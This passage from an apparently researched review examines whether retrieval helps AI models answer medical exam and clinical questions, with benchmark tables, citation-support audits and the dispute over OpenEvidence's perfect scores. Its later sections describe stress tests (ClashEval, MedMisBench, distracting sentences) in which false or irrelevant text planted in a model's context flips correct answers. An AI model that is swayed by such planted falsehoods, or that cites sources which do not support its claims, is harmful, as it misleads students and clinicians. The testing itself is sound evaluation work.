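Enhanced RAG beat conventional RAG for every model. Compared with no retrieval, it improved the weak models, but the strong ones gained little or got worse. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.9 points from the filter alone, 4.8 from the rewritten search alone and 6.6 from both. On the MedQA questions, the closest to the USMLE, its score fell from 67.2% without retrieval to 63.6% with conventional RAG, but rose to 74.0% with enhanced RAG. A school testing this model could therefore have concluded that retrieval was harmful or helpful, depending on which version it tried.

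The team also tested models on 2,019 dermatology consultation records from Yale's hospitals, which the models could not have seen in training. The models read the notes and listed possible diagnoses without being given options. The share of cases in which Llama-3.1-8B listed a documented diagnosis first was 10.5 percentage points higher with enhanced RAG than without retrieval, and the gain for the 70B version was 5.3 points. The team excluded the OpenAI models from this test because of privacy rules.

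Other teams have tried different repairs to the search. In the Korean study, a language model writes two descriptions, one of the likely diagnosis and one of its closest look-alike. A passage's score is its similarity to the first description minus its similarity to the second. Suppose the likely diagnosis is diverticulitis and the look-alike is bowel cancer. With invented numbers, a passage on diverticulitis might score 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 and one on bowel cancer 0.85 − 0.95 = −0.10, so the bowel cancer passage drops down the ranking. If the two descriptions are nearly the same, the subtraction also cancels out the useful signal, so the researchers subtract less as the descriptions become more similar.

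Llama-3-8B, an earlier small model, answered 51.5% of MedQA questions correctly with this method, up from 36.1% with ordinary retrieval. But the comparison doesn't include the same model without retrieval, so the method may only have restored accuracy that ordinary retrieval had reduced. A much larger model wrote the descriptions, and some of its knowledge probably reached the small one through the choice of passages.

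Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, replaced vector search with a language model for a corpus of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The model read a summary of each section and picked which sections to open. It opened fewer sections than a vector or keyword search would have, and the right one was among them more often. No model could read summaries of all of PubMed for each question, but the method would suit the materials for a single course.

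### Why the strongest models did not benefit

Neither conventional nor enhanced RAG improved GPT-5.4 or Qwen3.5-27B, the two models that performed best without retrieval. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.4 scored 85.4% without retrieval and 80.4% with conventional RAG. Enhanced RAG recovered most of that loss, raising the score to 84.4%.

Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of the established medicine in textbooks and PubMed, and that public test questions rarely require more. A relevant passage then repeats what the model has learned, while an irrelevant one can still mislead it. Any knowledge the model lacks is likely to be specialised and therefore harder to find. The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the test questions, and removing the few suspect ones barely changed the results.

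Today's leading chatbots are stronger than any of the nine models in the table. If the trend continues, adding retrieval to a top model will do little for its score on standard examination questions. But those questions seldom covered the material a school would most want retrieval for, such as a local protocol or a guideline that changed last month, so the effect of retrieval there is largely untested.

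Enhanced RAG still had many problems. The filter's F1 score, which combines the share of accepted passages that were right with the share of good passages accepted, was 0.62 out of 1. Medical raters examined 27 of the JAMA cases answered by Llama-3.1-8B. The enhancements raised coverage in the top eight passages from 33.6% to 41.1%, but 36.3% of the passages the model cited were still irrelevant. In six of the 27 cases, none of the top eight passages was relevant, one more case than with conventional RAG. Accuracy still rose from 27 correct out of 45 without retrieval to 32, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

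Rewriting the search also has a flaw, because it depends on the model's first guess. In the case of one sick child, the model first favoured parvovirus B19, a common childhood infection, so the search returned passages about parvovirus and none about ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne infection the child had. In cases like this, retrieval can make a wrong answer look better supported. When dermatologists compared the lists of diagnoses for 40 of the hospital patients, every version of the system missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of them.

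### Whether medical citations support their sentences

Kim and colleagues checked whether a cited passage contained something the question needed, but not whether it supported the sentence it was attached to, which is what a student who clicks the link wants to know. A 2026 article, *When fluency outpaces provenance*, distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. Most interfaces deal only with whether the source exists.

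A model can cite only real articles and still have few that support its claims. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions with references, which the models apparently wrote from memory. When told to cite papers by PubMed identification number, both models gave only numbers that led to real articles, but 96.3% of the articles GPT-4o cited and 85.7% of those GPT-5 cited did not support the claim. In one case, GPT-5 made a claim about skin emollients and gave the number of a paper on laparoscopic imaging. With ordinary reference styles, about 43% to 56% of the references that the researchers could trace did not support the sentences that cited them, and GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o.

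That last range probably makes the chatbots look worse than they are. A small AI checker judged the citations from titles and abstracts, but the support for a claim is often deep in the full text. The same checker rated only 54.2% of 57,000 citations in clinical guidelines written by people as supported, about the same as for the chatbots. Some of those guideline citations are wrong, since the team reviewed 100 that the checker had marked as contradicting their source and confirmed that 32 did. Still, a failure rate near half for both suggests that much of the measured failure comes from the checking method.

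Retrieval gives the model the text to work from as it writes, but this helps less than one might expect. The best-known audit is SourceCheckup, which Kevin Wu and colleagues published in 2025. By Zhang and colleagues' account, it found that half or more of the models' medical answers were not fully supported by the web sources they cited. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that retrieval-augmented models had the same problem. In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) ran four models on 500 biomedical questions with abstracts fetched from PubMed and checked each citation sentence by sentence. According to Zhang and colleagues, the sources fully supported only a minority of the cited claims.

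*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tests AI agents on unsolved biomedical research questions. An AI judge rated 41.2% of DeepSeek-V4's 3,342 citations of real papers as supporting the claim, 45.8% as supporting part of it and 13.1% as pointing to the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the last figure at 7.6%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, and their disagreement suggests that all such percentages are imprecise.

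Less evidence comes from teaching itself. *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education* (Zhong, Cao and Zhou, 2026) reviewed 42 studies of AI in training for ear, nose and throat medicine. Several reported that chatbots gave misattributed or non-existent references, or none at all. Most of these studies tested general chatbots, so they provide little evidence about retrieval.

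Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins did the most detailed study of where answers lose their support in the sources. They made the task about as easy as possible by generating 222 questions from the four guidelines, so the answer was always in the corpus. They gave the same retrieved sections to 14 models, and each model had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked whether the quotation appeared in the section, and an AI judge decided whether it supported the whole claim. On a sample of 70 cases, the judge agreed with two human raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other.

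The table follows the claims of five models through these checks. Each figure is a share of all the claims the model made.

| Model | Has a citation | Quotation is accurate | Quotation supports at least part | Quotation supports all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
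| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

Small models fail by leaving out citations or misquoting. Large models almost never misquote, and their failures are claims that the quotations don't fully support. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote that a pregnant patient should take 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quotation from the guideline included the drug, dose and purpose, but not when to start.

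Most of the shortfalls were extra details that the quotation didn't cover. A smaller number strengthened a recommendation or extended it to more patients than the guideline covered. Claude Opus 5 writes longer sentences than GPT-5.4, so each one contains more that needs support, but it also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length.

The missing details were usually in the guideline. When the researchers had a model search the retrieved sections again for better evidence, the share of fully supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 92.7% for GPT-5.4. So most of the partly supported claims were grounded in the sense defined earlier, but the models had quoted too little of the guideline to show it.

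A student can't tell from the screen whether the 12 weeks is in the next line of the guideline or the model supplied it from its parameters, because the short quotation looks the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues found that a stricter instruction, telling the model that its quotations must support every point of a sentence, helped most models but did not fully solve the problem.

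## Whether retrieval raises accuracy on exam questions

Retrieval can raise or lower a model's accuracy on exam questions. A good passage corrects some answers the model would have got wrong, but a bad one makes it miss some questions it would have got right.

### Rescued and spoiled answers

Let p be the share of questions that a model answers correctly without retrieval. Suppose retrieval rescues a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share b of the right ones. The change in accuracy is

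r(1 − p) − bp

which is zero at the break-even point

p = r / (r + b)

Retrieval raises the score of a model below that point and lowers the score of a model above it. As an illustration, take r = 0.20 and b = 0.03. These are invented numbers, and they put the break-even point at 0.20 / 0.23, or about 87%. For an examination of 1,000 questions they give:

| Accuracy without retrieval | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
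|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 15 | +8.5 points |
| 70% | 60 | 21 | +3.9 points |
| 87% | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| 95% | 10 | 28.5 | −1.9 points |

The retrieval pipeline is equally good in every row. The strongest model loses accuracy because retrieval has only 50 wrong answers to correct and 950 right answers it could make wrong.

Both r and b vary with the model and the pipeline. The questions a strong model still gets wrong tend to be hard, so r probably falls as models improve. Strong models may also be misled less often by bad passages, which would lower b. Cutting b to 0.01 would raise the break-even point to 95%, while cutting r to 0.05 and leaving b at 0.03 would lower it to about 63%. The formula therefore can't predict how retrieval will affect a particular chatbot, but it does explain why Kim and colleagues saw the gains shrink as the models' unaided accuracy rose.

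### The large gains of 2024

*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is the source of much of the optimism about medical RAG. It introduced MIRAGE, a test of 7,663 multiple-choice questions from five public sets, on which six models were run with and without retrieval. With retrieval, each model received 32 passages from PubMed, textbooks, StatPearls and Wikipedia. The often-repeated improvement of "up to 18%" is relative. GPT-3.5's average score rose from 60.7% to 71.6%, a gain of 10.9 percentage points.

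Only three of the five sets contain exam questions: MedQA, MedMCQA (from Indian medical entrance exams) and the medical part of MMLU, a general test. The other two contain questions about biomedical research, and the corpus included PubMed, which has the papers that answer them. The next table separates the two groups. Each figure is the change in accuracy with retrieval, in percentage points, and the last two columns are simple averages over the sets.

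| Model | MedQA | All three examination sets | Two research sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −1.2 | −2.2 | +19.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | +1.6 | +2.3 | +23.7 |
| Mixtral | −4.1 | −0.7 | +21.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | −2.9 | −1.8 | +10.5 |
| Meditron 70B | −2.1 | +1.4 | +5.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | −1.8 | +0.1 | +1.2 |

Nearly all of the well-known gain came from the questions about research. On MedQA, five of the six models did worse with retrieval, although a drop of one or two points on 1,273 questions could be due to chance.

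The research questions suited retrieval unusually well. On one of the two sets, GPT-4 without retrieval answered only 39.6% of the yes/no/maybe questions correctly, which left a lot of room for improvement. The retriever ranked the right abstract first for 79.6% of that set's questions. A student who asks a course bot what a particular lecture said is in a similar position, because the answer is in one known document. No single document contains the answer to a vignette about an 82-year-old with abdominal pain.

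### Results from 2026

In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader comparison, testing five open-weight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten datasets with four retrieval methods and four corpora. They found that retrieval typically added one or two points and that the choice of model mattered far more.

That summary slightly overstates how much retrieval helps on exams. Many of the small gains were on free-text questions, where the score measured how many words an answer shared with a reference answer. The researchers also averaged accuracy across the three exam sets for each of the 20 combinations of model and corpus. Only two combinations beat the same model without retrieval, both by half a point or less. Mistral-7B fell from 75.7% without retrieval to between 68.6% and 72.3% with it.

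Some of the figures are odd, however. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.8% on MedQA without retrieval, compared with 61.7% in *EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) and 67.2% in the Yale tests. The gap probably comes from differences in prompts or scoring, and an inflated baseline would leave less room for retrieval to improve accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B gained 2.6 points on MedQA with retrieval from Yahoo Answers posts and lost 8 points with retrieval from medical textbooks, and it is hard to believe that this difference reflects how useful the textbooks are. The overall lack of a consistent gain is more trustworthy than any single result.

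Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, did find a clear gain. Their corpus was a set of medical textbooks, and they took more care over the pipeline than most:

- They cut the books within sections and never in the middle of a sentence. Cutting at a fixed length gave results no better than having no retrieval.
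- A language model rewrote each vignette as a search query of about ten words. A long story about a boy whose asthma gets worse in spring became "allergic asthma pollen exposure Th2 IL-4 IgE class switching mediator".
- A second model compared the question with up to 150 candidate passages and kept the best six.

Llama3-Med42, an 8-billion-parameter medical model, scored 55.5% on MedQA without retrieval and 60.5% with the best retrieval pipeline. The researchers picked that pipeline after seeing the test results, which usually overstates the gain, but 19 of the 20 retrieval set-ups they tried with this model beat the baseline.

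The gain almost disappeared once the model reasoned step by step before answering. It then scored 59.7% without retrieval and 60.3% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. With the simplest pipeline, reasoning plus retrieval scored only 57.1%. Retrieval had mostly helped with questions that the model could also get right by reasoning for longer. Retrieval was faster, taking 14 minutes for the whole test compared with 53 for reasoning alone, but a student who waits a few seconds for a chatbot that already reasons will hardly notice the time saved.

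*Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports the largest recent gain for a fairly strong model. Its 32-billion-parameter model, which handles both images and text, could search in up to three rounds, though it answered about 61% of questions after the first. Its average accuracy over four question sets rose from 72.8% to 78.6%, and its MedQA score rose by 8.0 points. Retrieval must have corrected at least a fifth of the model's wrong answers, even if it made no right answers wrong. A text-only model of similar size scored 74.8% without retrieval, so part of the gain may only make up for a weaker baseline.

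### When the loss grows with the model

Retrieval hurt a larger model more than a smaller one in *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), which describes an app for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The app runs offline on an Android device and gives a small language model three passages from 87 clinical guidelines on maternal and newborn care. The main test was HealthBench, in which another AI model scored free-text answers against criteria written by physicians. Retrieval lowered the score by 0.01 for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 0.10 for one with 33 billion. The second loss is large, since models of roughly that size score about 0.26 without retrieval.

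Ren's explanation is much the same as the one Kim and colleagues gave for their strongest models. The small model's result is harder to explain, because it had many wrong answers to correct and still didn't benefit. On 312 cases written by Kenyan nurses, its answers included 32.8% of the key facts without retrieval and 27.9% with it. Retrieval therefore helps only when a model has wrong answers to correct and can use the text it receives.

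Exam questions were only a side test in this study. On 23,241 multiple-choice questions, an earlier version of the app scored 53.7% without retrieval and 51.9% with it. Ren attributes the drop to the corpus, which was about childbirth and off-topic for most of the questions. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a guideline corpus would do on questions within its subject.

One remedy is to skip retrieval when it is likely to do harm. Ren tested this on 300 questions with a different small model. Always choosing correctly between retrieval and no retrieval would have raised the share of key facts from 29.7% to 35.4%, but the similarity score did no better than chance at identifying the questions where retrieval helped. Discarding passages with low scores is therefore not enough to bring b close to zero.

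### Why the studies disagree

Retrieval raises accuracy most when the corpus contains a document that directly answers the question. Gains of ten or twenty points are then possible, as in the research half of MIRAGE. Exam vignettes, however, usually require several facts from different sources and some reasoning.

The choice of comparison model matters almost as much. Sultana and colleagues' five-point gain applies to a small model that must answer at once, and it nearly disappears when the same model reasons first. Most of today's chatbots do reason first, so a fair test would compare a study bot with the same model, given no passages and no limit on its reasoning. A school that tests its bot against a weaker model, or against the same model with its reasoning cut short, could easily credit retrieval with an improvement that came from the stronger model or the extra reasoning.

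Better searching accounts for some of the rest. Rewriting the query, searching again and re-ranking the results each raised scores in at least one of these studies. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used a single search and kept the top five records. Their results would probably have been better with those additions, but finding the right passage doesn't guarantee a gain. The team selected 100 research questions for which an AI judge confirmed that every retriever had fetched enough to answer. On these questions, Llama-3.1-70B improved from 41% to 66% with keyword search, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model of about the same size, fell from 38% to 35% with the same kind of evidence.

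### How irrelevant text spoils a right answer

A passage can be true and still lead a model to a wrong answer. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) added one irrelevant sentence to each MedQA question, which lowered accuracy by up to 17.9%. In one case, a man has slurred speech and poor balance and smells of alcohol, and the added sentence mentions that his aunt's friend carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o diagnosed low blood sugar and cited the candy as a reason.

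The researchers then gave the models relevant excerpts from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, instead of the silly sentences. The effect on accuracy ranged from a fall of 10.3% to a rise of 1.9%, and most models got worse. The excerpts ranked highest for similarity did no better than the others.

The irrelevant sentences hurt stronger models less. Accuracy fell by a little under 4% for commercial models and by about 11% for general models that anyone can download. This is evidence that b falls as models improve, which raises the break-even point. Those commercial models are now old, and current ones may be more robust.

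In October 2026 Hong and colleagues reported the same problem in nine smaller, downloadable models, which lost 7 to 13 points when given the same kind of sentence. The loss was 19 to 32 points when the researchers chose sentences that pointed to a particular wrong option. In its written reasoning, one model labelled a remark about a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers a red herring, then used it as a clue and answered "teardrop cells".

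Hong and colleagues also found a partial fix, which identifies the sentence that most influences the answer and blocks it if it fits badly with the rest of the case. This recovered 17 to 23 points but lost about two points on undisturbed questions. It probably wouldn't transfer well to a study bot, because a page about a look-alike disease would fit in with the case history, unlike a mention of a parrot, and the method could miss it.

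Retrieving too much text can also lower accuracy. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues mixed 20 unrelated documents into the good evidence for their 100 questions, Llama-3.1-70B's score with keyword search fell from 66% to 26%, below the 41% it scored with no documents. A tool that fetches five passages would normally collect far less irrelevant text, but the result is a reason to be cautious about simply raising the number of passages retrieved (k).

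A badly cut passage can also make a model less accurate than no passage at all. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), Google's small MedGemma model answered research questions with all, part or none of the abstract that answered them. It scored 34.5% with no abstract, 45.8% with a whole one, 44.5% with one half and 13.8% with the other half. The paper is inconsistent about which half did the harm. Its discussion attributes the drop to losing the opening, but its description of the method implies that the ending was the useful half. The second reading seems likelier, because the model scored 41.9% with only the results sentences and 28.9% with only the background.

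### How a conflicting passage spoils a right answer

A retrieved passage can also be on topic but contradict the correct answer that the model would have given without it. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how models of the time handled this. It used 1,294 questions, 249 of them about drug doses, and altered the answer in the accompanying document. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the wrong answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31% of the time. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, both adopted the correction about 90% of the time. Two models can therefore have the same r in the formula but very different b.

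The size of the error affected whether the model repeated it. The source gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. When the document was altered to 300 mg, the model still answered 20 mg, but when it was altered to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg. Plausible errors are therefore more dangerous than absurd ones, and an outdated guideline usually gives a plausible number, such as the old 250 mg dose of ceftriaxone.

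Newer models are still vulnerable to false information. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions with one added false sentence supporting a wrong option. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. On the MedQA questions, 46% of correct answers became wrong. High initial accuracy gave little protection. Gemini 3.1 Pro started at 83.5% and lost 65% of its correct answers, while GPT-5.4 started at 81.3% and lost 36%. False claims attributed to a guideline or another official document did the most damage.

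This is a stress test, because the researchers had each falsehood written to fit a particular wrong option, and a lecturer's slides will rarely contain one that fits so closely. In a second version, the models were given a true sentence for the correct option and false ones for all the others. Average accuracy barely changed, from 71.1% to 70.5%, but about 19% of the answers that had been right became wrong. As a rough estimate, that is one in eight of all answers, and nearly as many went from wrong to right. A school that compares only total scores with and without retrieval would miss these changes.

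The order of the passages also matters. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, asked six downloadable models 920 yes/no health questions, each with one web page supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it.

| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No page | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% |
| Wrong page only | 42.5% |
| Correct page, then wrong page | 82.5% |
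| Wrong page, then correct page | 71.4% |

Giving the models only the correct page raised accuracy by nine points, but adding the wrong page after it eliminated the gain. When the wrong page came first, accuracy was 11 points lower than with no pages. Reversing the order changed between 11% and 25% of the answers, depending on the model. A retriever that sorts by similarity cannot ensure that the correct page comes first.

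## What a high exam score shows about a medical AI tool

Companies that sell medical AI often advertise its scores on licensing questions, and a student could easily take a perfect score to mean that a tool is safe to learn from. OpenEvidence, a clinical search tool for doctors, has announced two perfect scores. Lazarus (2026) reports in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* that the tool is free, earns its money from advertising and labels the strength of the evidence behind each answer.

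### Two perfect scores

In a press release of 15 August, OpenEvidence (2025) said its AI was the first to score 100% on the USMLE. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* reported that the company launched a free tool at the same time that explains answers to medical students. The company tested the AI on an official set of sample questions, publicly available on the USMLE website, rather than the real exam, and skipped every question with an image.

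OpenEvidence also changed the data in two places, fixing a recording error in one Step 3 question and overruling the answer key on another. The second change was probably right, since seven psychiatrists and the official label of the antidepressant bupropion supported the AI's answer. But a company that re-examines the key only where its model disagrees will find errors that lower its score and miss questions where the model got credit for matching a wrong key.

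A perfect score also becomes more likely with more attempts. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each of 300 questions right, its chance of a perfect run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so twenty attempts would more likely than not include one. Synthio Labs, another medical AI company, reported that it reached 100% once in more than fifty runs. OpenEvidence's announcement of its perfect score doesn't include the number of runs. Synthio's staff then put one of the same questions to OpenEvidence, which got it wrong. This is weak evidence because it is a single reply in a competitor's test, and the public tool may not have been running the model that got the perfect score.

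The second claim came in September 2026 with a new model, Darwin, which answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test correctly. OpenEvidence ran this test too. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that the company put Claude Fable 5 at 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash at 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 99.1%. The best and worst of the four models therefore differed by six questions.

Answering 660 questions without an error is still impressive. If the true error rate were e, the chance of making no errors would be (1 − e)⁶⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when e is about 0.45%. The result is therefore consistent with an error rate as high as roughly one in 220 on similar questions. But the score measures agreement with the MedQA answer key, so if the key was outdated on any question, Darwin had to pick the outdated answer to score 100%.

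Students can't use Darwin. Access is by application and limited to partner institutions and researchers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. The platform's default model is Osler, which answers in about five seconds. Darwin scored well short of perfect on other tests, including 72.8% on MedXpertQA, a harder set of medical questions.

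### A comparison that OpenEvidence lost

A team led from NYU Langone Health in New York has published two versions of a study comparing clinical tools with general chatbots. The first, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), is a preprint from December 2025. Vishwanath also led the study of distracting sentences described above. The team tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant from the makers of the clinical reference UpToDate, against GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 items from MedQA and from HealthBench, the free-text test. GPT-5 came first. The two clinical tools did worse than the general models, with weaknesses in completeness, communication, awareness of context and reasoning about safety.

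*Nature Medicine* published the second version in June 2026, with newer general models and an extra test. The scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

| Tool | MedQA, 500 questions | HealthBench, 500 items (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 |
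| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

The MedQA scores of OpenEvidence and Claude differ by only three questions, which could easily be chance. The 39-question gap between OpenEvidence and Gemini almost certainly isn't chance. Retrieval may explain part of that gap, since it can lower a strong model's score, as the last section showed, but neither OpenEvidence nor Google publishes enough about its system for an outsider to check.

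OpenEvidence got 52 of these 500 questions wrong, a few months after it had announced a perfect score on questions of the same style. The two results are compatible because the questions differed, and the versions of the tool may have too. But they show that the perfect score announced in 2025 gave students little basis for predicting the tool's accuracy on another 500 questions.

The extra test used 100 real queries that physicians had typed into a language model. Twelve clinicians rated the replies without knowing which tool had written them, with three clinicians on each reply. The general models did better on most individual queries and on average. OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored about the same as the AI summary at the top of a Google search.

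### A comparison that OpenEvidence won

Later the same month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reached the opposite result. They used lightly reworded versions of 620 questions, covering 30 specialties, that doctors had asked OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June. OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each answered them, and the three general models could search the web. Then 149 practising US physicians, matched to questions in their own specialty, made 1,156 blinded comparisons between pairs of answers.

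For each pair of answers, a physician chose the better one, or called a tie, on five measures. The main result is the win difference, the share of comparisons a tool won minus the share it lost. For example, physicians preferred OpenEvidence's accuracy to GPT-5.5's in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5's in 14.7%, and called the rest ties, so OpenEvidence's win difference was 30.3 percentage points. The table gives each tool's average win difference against the other three, in percentage points.

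| Measure | OpenEvidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −1.5 | −2.1 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | −13.7 | +3.5 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −14.1 | −2.7 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | −3.8 | +3.1 | −30.2 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | −8.6 | +0.5 | −18.0 |

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the physicians who took part. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company. They fixed the statistical plan in advance, and Feng ran the analysis without knowing which tool was which. They also released the questions, answers and ratings, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

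The survey's weak point is its sample. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% of them finished the survey. About half of the raters had an OpenEvidence account. The company's lead in accuracy was 33.8 points among its own users and 22.6 among the others, so familiarity may explain some, but not most, of the lead.

It is also odd that OpenEvidence's biggest lead was on source quality, since physicians in the main analysis saw the text of each answer without its citations. They may have been reacting to guidelines named in the text or to how well the answer read. Among physicians who saw citations, the lead was larger, at 59.3 points.

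Every tool also did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence still came out ahead by 17.2 points when its answer was shorter. The physicians often disagreed with each other. Their weighted kappa, an agreement statistic like Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four measures and only 0.09 on verifiability. The researchers call the first range moderate to high, which overstates the agreement.

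### The argument over the two studies

OpenEvidence attacked the NYU study as soon as it appeared in *Nature Medicine*, and asked the journal to retract it and apologise. UpToDate also criticised the study. Spichak, in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, and Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, describe the criticisms.

The most serious problem is leaked questions. MedQA is public, and OpenEvidence argued that general models had seen its questions and answers in training. The journal's peer reviewers had raised the same concern. OpenEvidence had weakened its case by boasting of a perfect score on public sample questions the summer before. In September 2026, three months after calling MedQA contaminated, it advertised Darwin's 100% score on the test.

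The company also objected that HealthBench, which OpenAI created, rewards style. In the company's example, an answer scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header. The complaint is fair for that item, but a gap of 14 points or more would require many such items.

Another concern is that three AI models judged the answers in the benchmark tests, and models can favour answers from similar models. Feng and colleagues found this bias when they asked general models to repeat the physicians' comparisons, and it was strongest in GPT-5.5. But the AI judges still generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so this bias is unlikely to explain the NYU result by itself.

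UpToDate complained that the sample was small and not reproducible, and that there was no rigorous clinical standard for judging the answers. The NYU team released its scoring guide and some of the 100 real queries, but not all of them. The criticism holds for the real queries but is weaker for the 1,000 benchmark items, where a gap of 39 questions in 500 is large enough to be meaningful.

OpenEvidence also pointed out that the real queries were missing from the first submission. The team added them after reviewers questioned the two public benchmarks, which is an ordinary result of peer review. Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, two outside experts Spichak interviewed, thought the real queries were the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi added that general models are more fluent, which probably helped them with the raters.

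The last charge is a conflict of interest. OpenEvidence says members of the NYU team had asked to use its software to power an in-house medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stands by its results and disclosed relevant interests as the journal and the university require. Kucharski notes that some of the claims concern private events that outsiders can't verify. Even if the charge is true, the MedQA scores don't depend on the team's motives, though those motives might have influenced the choice of tests.

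Feng and colleagues suggest several reasons for the opposite results. The NYU study's 12 raters came from one institution, scored each answer separately and were not known to be matched to questions by specialty, while Feng's physicians compared answers side by side. The source of the queries may matter more. General models won in the NYU study, where the queries came from physicians using a hospital version of ChatGPT, while OpenEvidence won in Feng's, where they came from physicians using OpenEvidence. People probably learn what a tool is good at and bring it those questions, so each study may have favored the type of tool its queries came from.

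### Whether the questions were new to the model

Both sides of this dispute were arguing about tools for doctors, but a student needs to know whether a licensing score is evidence that a study aid is safe. A person who can pick the right option in hundreds of vignettes can usually also explain the choice and manage a patient without a list of answers to choose from. Examiners rely on that link when they test people, but it may not hold for a language model.

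The link weakens further if the model has seen the questions before. How much could leaked questions inflate a score? Suppose a model has memorised a share c of them and gets all of those right, and it answers the others correctly at a rate a. Its score is

s = c + (1 − c)a

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4% on MedQA in the NYU study, and OpenEvidence scored 89.6%. If Gemini were no better than OpenEvidence on new questions, it would need to have memorised three quarters of the MedQA questions to reach its score, while OpenEvidence had memorised none. That is possible, since the questions have been online since 2020, but it is a lot to assume, particularly as OpenEvidence's system may have learned from the same public text. Kim and colleagues also checked for memorised questions and found little effect.

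Leakage is therefore a poor explanation of why modern models pass, but it could easily change the ranking of tools that are a few points apart. It also undermines the most natural way for a student to test a bot, which is to paste in the official sample questions. OpenEvidence claimed its first record on those questions, and they are probably in the training data of any model trained on the web. A few questions newly written by a lecturer would be a better test.

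### Whether the score carries over to open questions

Licensing exam questions list the correct answer among the options. Students mostly ask study bots open-ended questions, such as why a patient's sodium is low or what to do next, so the bot has to decide what to include in its answer.

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on Chinese-language material. They gave ten models, including OpenEvidence, three kinds of task and scored the open-ended tasks against physician-written checklists.

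| Task | Range of scores across the ten models (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on guidelines | 0.975 to 0.997 |
| Written scenarios that state the clinical question | 0.292 to 0.658 |
| Real laboratory reports with the problem left unstated | 0.182 to 0.447 |

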